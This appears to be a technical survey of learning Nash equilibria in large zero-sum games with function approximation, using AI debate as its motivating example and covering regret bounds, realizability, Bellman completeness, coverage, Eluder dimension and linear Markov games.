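# Learning Equilibria of Large Games with Function Approximation

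## Why a table of information sets fails for games played in natural language

Learning in games, a field between game theory and machine learning, studies players who do not know a game's payoffs in advance and improve by playing it many times. Many of its sharpest results concern two-player zero-sum games, where one side wins what the other loses. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only her own. For games small enough to list every decision in a table, theorists have algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium, and they know almost exactly how many rounds of play this takes. Games whose moves are passages of text are too large for any table, so learners use function approximation, which replaces the table with a linear model, a neural network or some other function with far fewer parameters.

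One such game is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium both sides would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly defines a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering system to correct answers on almost all questions. Neither idea is much use if training ends far from equilibrium. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues,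 2026) still reports very little work on the learning problem, and points out that a winning strategy can exist without a learner being able to find it.

### Games, strategies and distance from equilibrium

An extensive-form game is represented as a tree of successive moves. Each internal node is a position where a player or chance moves, each branch is a move, and each leaf gives the payoffs. Players may not see everything that has happened. In poker, positions that differ only in the opponent's cards look the same to a player, so she must act in the same way at all of them. Such a set of positions is called an information set. Theorists nearly always assume perfect recall, which means that players remember their own past moves and observations. This assumption gives each player's information sets a tree structure of their own (Fiegel, Ménard et al., *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect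 information games*, 2022). A strategy, or policy, assigns to every information set a probability distribution over the moves available there. A tabular learner stores a separate distribution for each information set.

A Markov game represents play as a sequence of states that both players observe, rather than as a tree. The next state depends on the current state and both actions. If each player receives only signals about the state, the game is a partially observable Markov game. The tree and Markov descriptions overlap. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes hidden-information games as partially observable Markov games in which exactly one history leads to each state, so the states form a tree.

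Let $V(\mu,\nu)$ be Alice's expected payoff when she plays strategy $\mu$ and Bob plays $\nu$. Alice wants this number high and Bob wants it low. The exploitability of the pair is

$$\max_{\mu'} V(\mu',\nu)-\min_{\nu'} V(\mu,\nu').$$

The left-hand term is what Alice could earn with a best response to Bob's strategy, and the right-hand term is what Bob could limit her to with a best response to hers. In equilibrium both equal the value of the game, so their difference is zero. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) notes that exploitability is never negative and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Some authors call this quantity NashConv and use "exploitability" for half of it, so published figures can differ by a factor of two. An epsilon-Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating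 alone, and any pair with exploitability at most $\varepsilon$ is one.

### Why low regret is enough

Computing an equilibrium looks like a joint problem, since each strategy has to be good against the other. Regret splits it in two. Suppose Alice and Bob play $T$ episodes with strategies $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$. Alice's regret is the gap between what she earned and what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned against the same opponents, and Bob's is the mirror image:

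$$R_A=\max_{\mu'}\sum_t V(\mu',\nu_t)-\sum_t V(\mu_t,\nu_t)$$

$$R_B=\sum_t V(\mu_t,\nu_t)-\min_{\nu'}\sum_t V(\mu_t,\nu')$$

Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs from actual play and leaves Alice's best total against Bob's sequence of strategies, minus the lowest total to which Bob could have held Alice's sequence. Because $V$ is linear in each player's strategy, an average payoff against many strategies equals the payoff against their average. Dividing the difference between the totals by $T$ therefore gives the exploitability of the averaged pair, which equals $(R_A+R_B)/T$. This holds regardless of how either player learned. If both regrets grow like $\sqrt{T}$, the average strategies approach equilibrium at rate $1/\sqrt{T}$.

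In a game with several moves, $V$ is linear in a strategy only when the strategy is in sequence form, which gives the probability of a player's whole run of moves up to a given point. (*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) uses the same form when it moves from matrix games to trees.) Suppose that in one episode Alice always opens with a certain claim and cites evidence when Bob challenges it. In another, she opens with the claim one time in ten and changes the subject when challenged. Averaging her two replies to the challenge gives an even split. But her first strategy reaches the challenge ten times as often as her second, so the correct average cites evidence ten times out of eleven.

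The conclusion also applies only to the average strategies, and the current strategies may cycle while their average converges. Irving and colleagues worried that this could happen in debate. Both sides learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practice it, and then lose for a while to a debater who goes back to lying. The argument also requires payoffs that sum to a constant. In general games, low regret against the best fixed strategy yields only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over play from which no player gains by committing beforehand to one fixed strategy.

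### What a table costs

Low regret is hard to achieve in few episodes under bandit feedback, where a player sees only her own information sets, moves and rewards, and never what the opponent knew or what would have happened if she had moved differently. Suppose Alice has $X$ information sets with $A$ moves at each, and Bob has $Y$ information sets with $B$ moves at each. Bai and colleagues prove that about $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of self-play are enough to find an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor of $H^3$ for a game of length $H$. The best earlier bound grew with the squares of $X$ and $Y$.

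In each episode of their algorithm, Balanced Online Mirror Descent, Alice plays her current strategy and records the path she took. For each decision on the path, she estimates the loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability that her own moves would lead there, so that rare visits count for more. A small correction keeps the estimates from becoming too large. She then shifts her strategy towards the moves with low estimated loss, under a penalty for straying far from the previous strategy. Bai and colleagues balance the algorithm by weighting this penalty by the number of decisions that follow each move, so that large branches of the tree get their share of the learning. Alice's regret against the best fixed strategy in hindsight is then at most about $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$. Dividing this bound by $T$ and requiring the result to be below $\varepsilon$ gives the episode count.

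The algorithm requires the shape of the tree in advance. Fiegel and colleagues give a variant that does not, and it reduces the factor of $H^3$ to $H^2$. When the shape is known, they reduce the factor to $H$.

No algorithm can do much better. Bai and colleagues show that for any learner there is a game on which its expected exploitability stays at $\varepsilon$ or more unless it plays on the order of $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Fiegel and colleagues prove a matching bound for learners that only have to succeed with high probability. One explanation for this number, which Bai and colleagues mention in a footnote, uses games with just one move per episode. Suppose there are $X$ rooms with $A$ slot machines in each, and in each episode chance sends Alice to a random room, where she pulls one lever. In every room, one machine pays more often than the rest by a margin of about $\varepsilon$.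 Telling that machine from an ordinary one takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls, so Alice needs about $A/\varepsilon^2$ pulls per room and $XA/\varepsilon^2$ in all. The factor $X$ appears because the rooms are unrelated, so pulls in one room teach Alice nothing about the others.

This is a worst case, and many games are easier. For matrix games, where each player makes a single choice, *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) shows that an existing bandit algorithm does better when good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. It leaves open whether the same is true of extensive-form games. Even if it is, wide margins would reduce only the number of times each action must be tried, and games played in language are hard because they have so many information sets.

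### Counting transcripts

Language models read and write tokens, which are word fragments. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and Alice opens a debate with a message of 100 tokens, she can choose from $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, messages. Bob must be able to answer any of them, and since he can tell them apart, each one gives him a separate information set. So $Y$ is at least $10^{470}$ before he replies. If he also writes 100 tokens, Alice must be able to respond to about $10^{940}$ transcripts.

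Treating each token as a move reduces a player's options from $10^{470}$ to 50,000, but it makes every unfinished message an information set. Alice's opening alone contributes about $10^{465}$ of them, and with 50,000 moves at each, the table again needs about $10^{470}$ entries. Counting only sensible text doesn't help much. If just two continuations were worth considering at each token, 100 tokens would still allow about $10^{30}$ messages, while a laboratory that ran a billion debates every second for a century would complete about $3\times10^{18}$. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same difficulty. It puts the number of actions in a language game at $2^n$ for responses of length $n$, with $n$ in the hundreds or thousands, and calls it infeasible even to enumerate them.

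Memory is a lesser problem than the table's untrained entries. Methods that sweep the whole tree need at least $X+Y$ operations per step, as Fiegel and colleagues point out, but Balanced Online Mirror Descent changes only the entries along the path just played, so a program could create those entries when it needs them. For almost every message that Alice might send, however, Bob's entry would still hold its starting value, a uniform distribution over tokens, and his reply would be gibberish. Even if Alice settles on a few favourite openings and Bob learns to answer those well, his exploitability stays high, because it measures what Alice could gain by sending the best message available to her, which may be one Bob has never seen.

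The main hard instance behind the lower bound of Bai and colleagues is a game in which a player makes $H$ choices in a row and each complete sequence has its own random payoff, unrelated to the others. If the choices are tokens, this is a debate before a judge whose opinion of one message has no bearing on her opinion of any other, even one that differs by a comma. Nobody could learn to persuade such a judge. Real judges react similarly to paraphrases, and a bad argument about one bridge is usually a bad argument about another. Debate may therefore be learnable despite the bound, but any useful guarantee has to assume something about how positions resemble each other, and a table assumes nothing about this.

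The older approach is to shrink the game until a table fits. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) let a debater choose only among three styles of argument (logos, ethos and pathos) and leave the wording to a language model. They could then run counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard tabular solver that keeps a small regret-minimising learner at every information set. Over 200 generated games, the average NashConv in the debate domain was 0.024, and a player who switched from unguided text to the solver's advice gained 0.106 on average. These are good results for the small game, but this NashConv counts only gains from changing the instruction, and a debater free to write any text might gain much more. A separate model also recognised the intended style in only 75 of 100 messages. The researchers also try a method that invents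 new instructions as it runs, but concede that it can never explore the whole of language.

### Which kind of game a debate is

Each theorem about learning assumes a game model, and a small change in the rules of a debate can change which model applies. In the simplest form, the debaters take turns and everyone sees every statement. The transcript so far, including the question, then fully describes the position, so each information set contains a single position. This makes the debate a game of perfect information, like chess. It is also a Markov game whose state is the transcript. Each move appends text, and the reward comes at the end with the verdict. In such games each side has an optimal strategy that never randomises, because one can work backwards from the final statements and pick a best move at every point.

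Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, separate an answering phase from an argumentation phase. In their basic model, both debaters know the true state of the world and choose their answers simultaneously. The argument that follows is a perfect-information game with a definite value, so the answering phase is a symmetric matrix game whose entries are those values. If one answer at least ties with every other in argument, both debaters can give it. If the answers beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, only a randomised choice is safe. Debaters may also need to randomise if they make simultaneous statements later in the debate. Irving and colleagues considered this variant as a way to remove any advantage in speaking first, though the resulting game may be noisier and harder to learn.

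Private evidence requires a different model. Kovařík and Carey list debaters with imperfect observations of the world as an extension. In the meeting-scheduling game of Gemp and colleagues, every message goes into a public thread, but each player alone knows which days she is free and how much she values them. Her information set is defined by the transcript and her own private information, and it contains all positions that differ only in the other side's private information. Players can therefore bluff, and good play generally has to be random to avoid revealing what they know.

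| Form of debate | Game model | What needs a table entry | Randomised play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating turns, visible transcript | Perfect-information game, or turn-based Markov game | Each transcript | Not needed |
| Simultaneous answers or statements, visible afterwards | Markov game | Each transcript | Needed in general |
| Private evidence | Extensive-form game with hidden information, or partially observable Markov game | Each transcript joined with the player's own evidence | Needed in general |

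Current training runs mostly resemble the top row. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a generator solves a mathematics problem and a critic attacks the solution. They take alternating visible turns, and a weaker model judges. Each side also reasons in a private chain of thought that neither the opponent nor the judge can read. This secrecy would be harmless between ideal players, because the private text contains no evidence that the other side doesn't already have or couldn't work out. But real networks have limited capacity, and Irving and colleagues remarked that such limits can make a perfect-information game behave like one with hidden information. They suggested letting each debater read the other's activations. The classification matters because, as Bai and colleagues stress, results for Markov games with observed states imply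 nothing about games with hidden information.

### Sharing what is learned across positions

Function approximation replaces the table's separate entries with a rule that covers all positions. In the linear version, a fixed feature map turns a transcript and a candidate reply into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the learner predicts the payoff as a weighted sum of them. The learner has only $d$ weights to fit, and each finished debate adjusts weights that also affect predictions for debates not yet held. Bounds can then potentially depend on $d$ where the tabular bounds depend on $X$, and theorists have proved such bounds for linear models even in some games with hidden information. These bounds require an assumption, typically that the chosen function class contains the true values (realizability) or that backing up any function in the class by one step gives another function in the class (completeness).

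The function may approximate values, meaning the payoff a player can expect from a given position and move. If the players can see the transcript, this value is a forecast of the verdict. With hidden information, the value of a move depends on which of several indistinguishable positions the player is in, and the probability of each position depends on how the opponent plays. Solvers such as counterfactual regret minimisation use the counterfactual value, which is the expected payoff at an information set, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there.

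The function may also be the policy itself, a network that reads the transcript and produces the next message. Kenton and colleagues train one network to play both generator and critic. The judge votes eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is the remainder, apart from penalties for faulty format or for critiques that exceed a limit of 50 to 150 words. Any update after one problem changes how the network argues about all the others. The regret argument does not automatically carry over, because it concerns the average of the strategies played, and averaging the weights of several networks does not generally produce the average of their strategies.

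The remaining option is to approximate the game's transitions and rewards and then plan in the approximation. In a debate the transitions are trivial, since each statement is added to the transcript, so only the judge is unknown. Lechner and colleagues model the judge as an unknown member of a known class of verifiers, each of which maps a question and a transcript to a verdict. One of their examples has a single special question whose answer the debaters must discover, and infinitely many ordinary questions whose answer is always 0. For each ordinary question, one of two opening arguments is irrefutable, and the class allows every possible assignment of winning arguments to questions. Debaters who cooperate to find the right answers make at most one mistake, however long the sequence of questions, but debaters who oppose each other and minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half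 of all rounds. A debater's regret here is the number of rounds she lost that another reply could have won. Knowing the class of verifiers helps debaters find the correct answers, because those follow a pattern across questions. The winning arguments follow no such pattern, so a debater has to learn them separately for each question, as if the questions were unrelated slot machines.

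## What a function class must satisfy

Theorems about learning with a function class, the set of candidate functions from which the learner may choose, hold only if the class fits the game. For a single agent, most of these theorems draw on four assumptions. Realizability means that the class contains the optimal value function, which gives the true values under optimal play. Bellman completeness means that the backup of any function in the class is also in the class, or in a designated helper class. A function's backup is the set of values it implies one step earlier when it is used as the forecast from the next step onwards. Coverage means that the data include the situations that the strategies under evaluation would reach. A small Eluder dimension means that a learner that has fitted all earlier observations can make a large error on the next one only a limited number of times.

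A function class must represent the backups of wrong candidates as well as the optimal value function. A candidate's backup values each move at its immediate reward plus the expected value the candidate gives the next state. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) traces this requirement to how learners test candidates on data. The optimal value function equals its own backup, but the data show only the state that happened to follow each move, not the expectation over possible next states. Suppose a move leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The true function values the move at 1/2, so it misses by 1/2 every time, a squared error of 1/4. A false candidate that also values the move at 1/2 but the two states at 3/4 and 1/4 misses by only 1/4 at both steps, for a total squared error of 1/8. The learner therefore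 prefers the false candidate, however much data it has.

In general, the squared error equals the true Bellman error (the squared gap between a candidate and its backup) plus the variance of the next state's value. To remove the variance, the learner fits a helper function to the same targets and subtracts its squared error. In the example, this leaves the true function with an error of 0 and the false one with an error of 1/16. The subtraction works only if the helper class contains the candidate's backup. Because the learner has to test every candidate, the class must contain every candidate's backup. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) cites proofs that with realizability alone, a learner may need exponentially many samples in the worst case.

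### The assumptions with two players

Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, carry these conditions over to zero-sum Markov games. A candidate $f$ now assigns a number $f_h(s,a,b)$ to each step $h$, state $s$, move $a$ by Alice and move $b$ by Bob. In any one state these numbers form a payoff matrix, and there are two natural ways to value it:

$$V_{f,h}(s)=\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\ \mu^\top f_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)\,\nu,\qquad V^{\mu}_{f,h}(s)=\min_{\nu}\ \mu_h(s)^\top f_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)\,\nu.$$

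On the left, Alice plays the equilibrium strategy of the matrix. On the right, she has committed to a policy $\mu$ and Bob replies as well as he can. Each valuation has its own backup. Write $r_h$ for the reward and $P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)$ for the probability that the next state is $s'$. The Nash Bellman operator $\mathcal T_h$ adds the expected equilibrium value of the next state to the reward:

$$(\mathcal T_h f)(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{f,h+1}(s').$$

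The operator $\mathcal T_h^{\mu}$ for a fixed policy uses the value of $\mu$ against Bob's best reply instead:

$$(\mathcal T_h^{\mu} f)(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V^{\mu}_{f,h+1}(s').$$

Let $Q^*$ be the equilibrium value function. Let $\mu_f$ be the policy Alice would play if she took $f$ to be correct, and $Q^{\mu_f,\dagger}$ the value of that policy against an opponent who best-responds to it. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest gap over all states and moves. Realizability then requires that for every $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ and every step $h$, there are functions $Q_h$ and $Q'_h$ in $\mathcal F_h$ with

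$$\|Q^*_h-Q_h\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\text{real}}\quad\text{and}\quad \|Q^{\mu_f,\dagger}_h-Q'_h\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\text{real}}.$$

Completeness uses a helper class $\mathcal G$. For every $f$ and $f'$ in $\mathcal F$ and every step $h$, there must be functions $Q_h$ and $Q'_h$ in $\mathcal G_h$ with

$$\|\mathcal T_h f-Q_h\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\text{comp}}\quad\text{and}\quad \|\mathcal T^{\mu_f}_h f'-Q'_h\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\text{comp}}.$$

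Both conditions ask more than their single-agent versions. For one agent, realizability concerns a single function, the optimal value. Here it also concerns the value of every policy that some candidate would induce, however bad the candidate. Completeness for one agent requires at most $N$ backups per step from a class of $N$ functions. The game version can require another $N^2$, because it combines every induced policy with every candidate. The extra demands come from the goal. To find out how exploitable Alice's policy is, the learner has to estimate how it would do against its worst opponent, and for that it needs functions that describe such contests. (Jin and colleagues' algorithm, GOLF_with_Exploiter, trains a second player for this purpose.)

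A more modest goal can make the second half of each condition unnecessary. Jin and colleagues drop both second halves when Alice faces an opponent she does not control and wants only to earn about the value of the game on average. But she may then never discover her own weaknesses, because a weak opponent does not exploit them. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) treats games whose transitions may differ from those in training, and still relies on completeness or a version that allows for projection onto the class. Zhou and Wei warn that their bound on regret against the game's value does not certify an approximate Nash equilibrium.

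Some earlier theorems needed an even stronger property, optimistic closure. Suppose a function assigns to each state and pair of moves the highest value that any still plausible candidate gives it. Optimistic closure requires this function to be a plausible candidate too. Tables have this property, but Jin and colleagues give an example in rock-paper-scissors where it fails. Three of their candidates each raise a different winning payoff from 1 to 1.1. The combined function raises all three, which no candidate does. With their full set of candidates, the problem that the earlier algorithms must solve in every episode has no solution.

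### A class that contains the answer and still fails

A small game shows how realizability and completeness differ. In step 1, Alice picks one of two topics. In step 2, she cites one of two weak sources while Bob, who can check only one, chooses which to leave unchecked. Alice scores only if she cites the unchecked source. Her payoff matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(t_1,t_2)$ on the first topic, with these numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathrm{diag}(t_1,2t_2)$ on the second. Both matrices are linear in $t$, so a linear class with two weights represents the step 2 payoffs exactly.

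To value $\mathrm{diag}(a,b)$, suppose Alice cites the first source with probability $p$. Bob can hold her to the smaller of $pa$ and $(1-p)b$. She does best by making the two equal, which gives $p=b/(a+b)$ and a value of $ab/(a+b)$. This formula is not linear in $a$ and $b$. If the true weights are $t=(1,1)$, a learner that also considers $t=(1,3)$ faces these numbers:

| Candidate at step 2 | Values it implies for the two topics | What its policy really guarantees Alice |
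|---|---|---|
| $t=(1,1)$, the truth | $(1/2,\ 2/3)$ | $(1/2,\ 2/3)$ |
| $t=(1,3)$ | $(3/4,\ 6/7)$ | $(1/4,\ 2/7)$ |

Suppose the class at step 1 is linear with one feature, equal to 3 for the first topic and 4 for the second. It contains the equilibrium values $(1/2,2/3)$, which are one sixth of $(3,4)$, so it is realizable in the single-agent sense. Completeness fails because the class does not contain $(3/4,6/7)$, whose entries are in the ratio 7 to 8, not 3 to 4. The payoffs go up to 6, but dividing them all by 6 puts them in $[0,1]$ without changing the ratios.

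The last column of the table matters for the stricter, two-player form of realizability. A player who believes in $t=(1,3)$ cites the first source too often, and Bob can limit her to $(1/4,2/7)$. These entries are also in the ratio 7 to 8, so the one-feature class fails the second half of Jin and colleagues' realizability condition too. A finite class can satisfy both halves of realizability but fail completeness. One example contains both candidates at step 2 and the pairs $(1/2,2/3)$ and $(1/4,2/7)$ at step 1. Completeness fails because $(3/4,6/7)$ is missing, unless a helper class supplies that pair along with the other two.

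Enlarging a class can cause this failure. A class that contains only the true value function at each step is realizable and complete. Adding $t=(1,3)$ at step 2 keeps the equilibrium value in the class but creates a backup outside it. Chen and Jiang show more generally that, for single agents, adding functions never breaks realizability but may break completeness. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a single new function can break completeness, although one would not expect it to make learning much harder. In games, as the example shows, adding functions can also break the second half of realizability, because each new candidate induces a new policy whose true value the class must contain.

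### Approximate classes and infinite ones

No practical class satisfies these conditions exactly, which is why they include the error terms $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{comp}}$. Misspecification is the error that remains when even the best function in the class is wrong. In the example, the closest the one-feature class comes to $(3/4,6/7)$ is a gap of $3/49$ on each topic, or about 0.01 once the payoffs lie in $[0,1]$. That looks harmless, but errors accumulate over a game. Jin and colleagues guarantee a policy whose shortfall against a best-responding opponent is at most a constant times

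$$\varepsilon+H\sqrt d\,(\varepsilon_{\text{real}}+\varepsilon_{\text{comp}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $d$ is a complexity measure related to the Eluder dimension. With $H=10$ and $d=100$, a misspecification of 0.01 can use up the entire payoff range. More episodes shrink $\varepsilon$ but not the second term. This is an upper bound, so a learner may do much better, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

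The bounds in the basic theorems depend on the number of functions in the class, but linear classes and networks with real-valued weights contain infinitely many. A covering replaces such a class with a finite set of functions, chosen so that every function in the class lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set. For example, the functions $f(x)=wx$ with $w$ and $x$ between 0 and 1 are covered to within 0.01 by the 50 functions with weights 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99. With $d$ such weights, and non-negative features that add up to at most 1, $50^d$ functions are enough. Bounds depend on the logarithm of this number, which is about $3.9d$. Jin and colleagues show that replacing a class by its covering adds only $\epsilon$ to each of the two error terms.

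This device does not help with a table. For a table of $N$ unrelated entries between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives a logarithm of about $3.9N$, and for text $N$ was at least $10^{470}$. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ functions, which gives a logarithm of about 11 billion. That is still far too large for a useful bound on the number of debates, but it is not astronomical like the table's logarithm.

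Such counts for linear classes assume that the weights stay bounded, which completeness does not ensure. Suppose 100 states in a table all lead to one winning state. Backing up a function whose only nonzero weight is a 1 on the winning state gives a function with 100 weights of 1, so the Euclidean norm of the weight vector grows from 1 to 10. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) shows that for a single agent this growth can be arbitrarily large.

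### What the data must cover

Coverage matters most when the learner has a fixed set of recorded games. The usual measure divides how often a strategy reaches each situation by how often that situation appears in the data, and takes the largest ratio. In Chen and Jiang's analysis, the number of samples needed is proportional to this ratio, which must be bounded for every possible strategy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a slot machine with two arms to show why this requirement is too strict. If 99 of 100 recorded pulls are of the good arm, always pulling the good arm gives a ratio of 1.01 and always pulling the bad one gives 100. The bound has to use 100, even though the learner has no reason to choose the bad arm.

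Data that covers one good strategy can be enough for a single agent, but data for a game must also cover deviations, because an equilibrium is defined by what players would earn if they deviated (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023, *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*). Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 moves each and the equilibrium is a single pair of moves. To confirm that it is an equilibrium, we need data on that pair and on each player's 99 other moves against the other's equilibrium move, which makes 199 of the 10,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume approximate realizability and completeness for every policy in a chosen class and every deviation a player might consider, although they average the errors over distributions of situations instead of taking the maximum.

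A function class can reduce the amount of data needed. Zhang and colleagues compare a candidate's squared Bellman error in the situations a strategy reaches with its squared error in the data, rather than comparing raw frequencies. Suppose every candidate's error on the second topic is exactly twice its error on the first. Recordings of the first topic alone then give a coefficient of 4, although the raw frequency ratio for the second topic is infinite.

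### Counting surprises

A learner that collects its own data can go where it is uncertain, so it needs to know how many times its predictions can still fail. The Eluder dimension measures this. In the version that Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs $x_i$ and candidates $f_i$ such that each candidate nearly agrees with the truth $f^*$ on all earlier inputs and misses on the current one:

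$$\sum_{j<i}\bigl(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\bigr)^2\le\varepsilon^2\quad\text{but}\quad |f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|>\varepsilon.$$

The definition takes the worst case over $f^*$ and over all error levels of at least $\varepsilon$.

If at most one of 100 doors hides a prize, a learner who has found nothing behind 99 of them can still be wrong about the last, so the Eluder dimension is 100. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) shows that the dimension never exceeds the number of inputs and equals it when the inputs are unrelated, as in a table. The measure is pessimistic because it assumes the inputs arrive in the least helpful order. If the doors are instead empty up to some unknown point and have prizes from there on, a learner who opens them in that order can again be wrong 100 times, while a learner who chose the doors could find the boundary in about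 seven tries by halving the range.

Linear functions of $d$ features have an Eluder dimension of about $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the length of the weight vector. The dimension is this small because each surprise reveals something about a new direction, so observations on some inputs help predict the output on others. This no longer holds for a single ReLU unit, the simplest step towards a neural network, which computes a weighted sum and outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. Li and colleagues prove that the class of single ReLU units on $d$ inputs has dimension at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. With 20 inputs, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about $10^{14}$. The dimension is so large because a unit can be zero everywhere except on a small patch of inputs. There is room for exponentially many separate patches, and observing zero on one gives little information about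 the rest.

A nonlinear class can still have a small Eluder dimension. Li and colleagues give the example of parities, which are products of some subset of $d$ signs. Their Eluder dimension is at most $d$, although writing them as a linear model followed by an increasing function takes about $2^{d/2}$ features. Jin and colleagues avoid part of the problem of large Eluder dimensions by measuring the dimension of Bellman errors instead, over the distributions of situations that strategies produce where this gives a smaller number. Their dimension therefore depends on the game as well as the class, and may be small even if the class alone has a large Eluder dimension.

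### What this would mean for debate transcripts

None of these works studies debate, so how they apply to it has to be inferred. In the simplest form of debate, the two sides alternate turns that everyone can see, and the equilibrium value of a transcript is the verdict Alice would get if both sides argued perfectly from there on. If debate works as intended, this value separates right answers from wrong ones as soon as the answers are stated. Realizability therefore requires the class to contain a function that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones before any argument takes place. This may be reasonable, since the debaters are supposed to be more capable than the judge, but it is doubtful for questions on which the debaters themselves need the argument to find the truth.

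The other half of realizability is harder to believe. Suppose some setting of a network's weights induces a debater who concedes whenever Bob mentions a certain statute. Another setting of the same network would have to predict defeat for that debater wherever Bob can bring the statute up, and likewise for every other weakness that some setting produces. To see what completeness requires, consider a transcript that ends with Alice's statement. Backing up a candidate $f$ means finding the reply that $f$ rates worst for Alice among some $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. If $f$ is badly trained, an odd string of characters may well decide the result. A network of the same size has no obvious way to reproduce that search in one pass. A larger helper network might come closer, and the theorems' bounds grow only with the logarithm of the helper class's size.

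Transitions in debate are deterministic, so the variance that forced Chen and Jiang to introduce a helper class disappears. A judge's verdict may still be noisy, but that noise affects all candidates equally. Completeness may therefore matter less for debate than for games with random transitions, at least for testing candidates. This follows from their formula but is not a theorem about debate.

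A debate program can also return to any earlier point by loading part of a transcript. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves that a single agent with this ability can learn given only realizability of the optimal value and low coverability. Coverability is the coverage ratio that the best possible data set would achieve against all strategies. It is enormous for unrestricted text, because any distribution over $10^{470}$ messages gives some message a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and the strategy that always sends this message has a ratio of at least $10^{470}$. Such a result could apply to debate only if it limited the strategies, for instance to those close to a given language model, or measured coverage through the function class as Zhang and colleagues do.

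Experiments cannot confirm these assumptions, because the assumptions concern the largest error over all transcripts and, for completeness, over all candidates too. In *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Lagoudakis and Parr (2002) already thought it essentially impossible to compute the largest Bellman error in a large state space. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of single-agent theory, Steier (2026) considers completeness rarely checkable in practice.

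Steier proposes a partial test for linear classes, which fits value functions to data from a random policy and checks whether their Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the length of the task. If they do, the class is misspecified. For debate, a random policy would write gibberish, so the data would have to come from trained debaters, and a good result would be weak evidence about arguments they never make. Even the error on a single transcript is hard to measure, because the backup depends on Bob's best reply. A tester who samples 1,000 replies and uses the one that is worst for Alice may still overestimate her value, since Bob may have a better reply outside the sample.

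## Theorems for Markov games with linear or low-rank structure

One way to guarantee completeness is to restrict the game. In a linear Markov game, a known feature map turns each state and pair of moves into $d$ numbers, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those numbers. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that provably learns an equilibrium of such a game by playing it, without a simulator that supplies next states on request. The amount of play it needs depends on $d$ but not on the number of states or moves.

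### Why every backup is linear

Write $\phi(s,a,b)$ for the features of state $s$, move $a$ by Alice and move $b$ by Bob. At each step $h$, Xie and colleagues assume that

$$r_h(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\theta_h\quad\text{and}\quad P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\psi_h(s').$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but neither the reward weights $\theta_h$ nor the transition weights $\psi_h$. Now take any function $V$ that assigns values to next states. Its backup is

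$$r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s')=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\Bigl(\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\psi_h(s')V(s')\Bigr).$$

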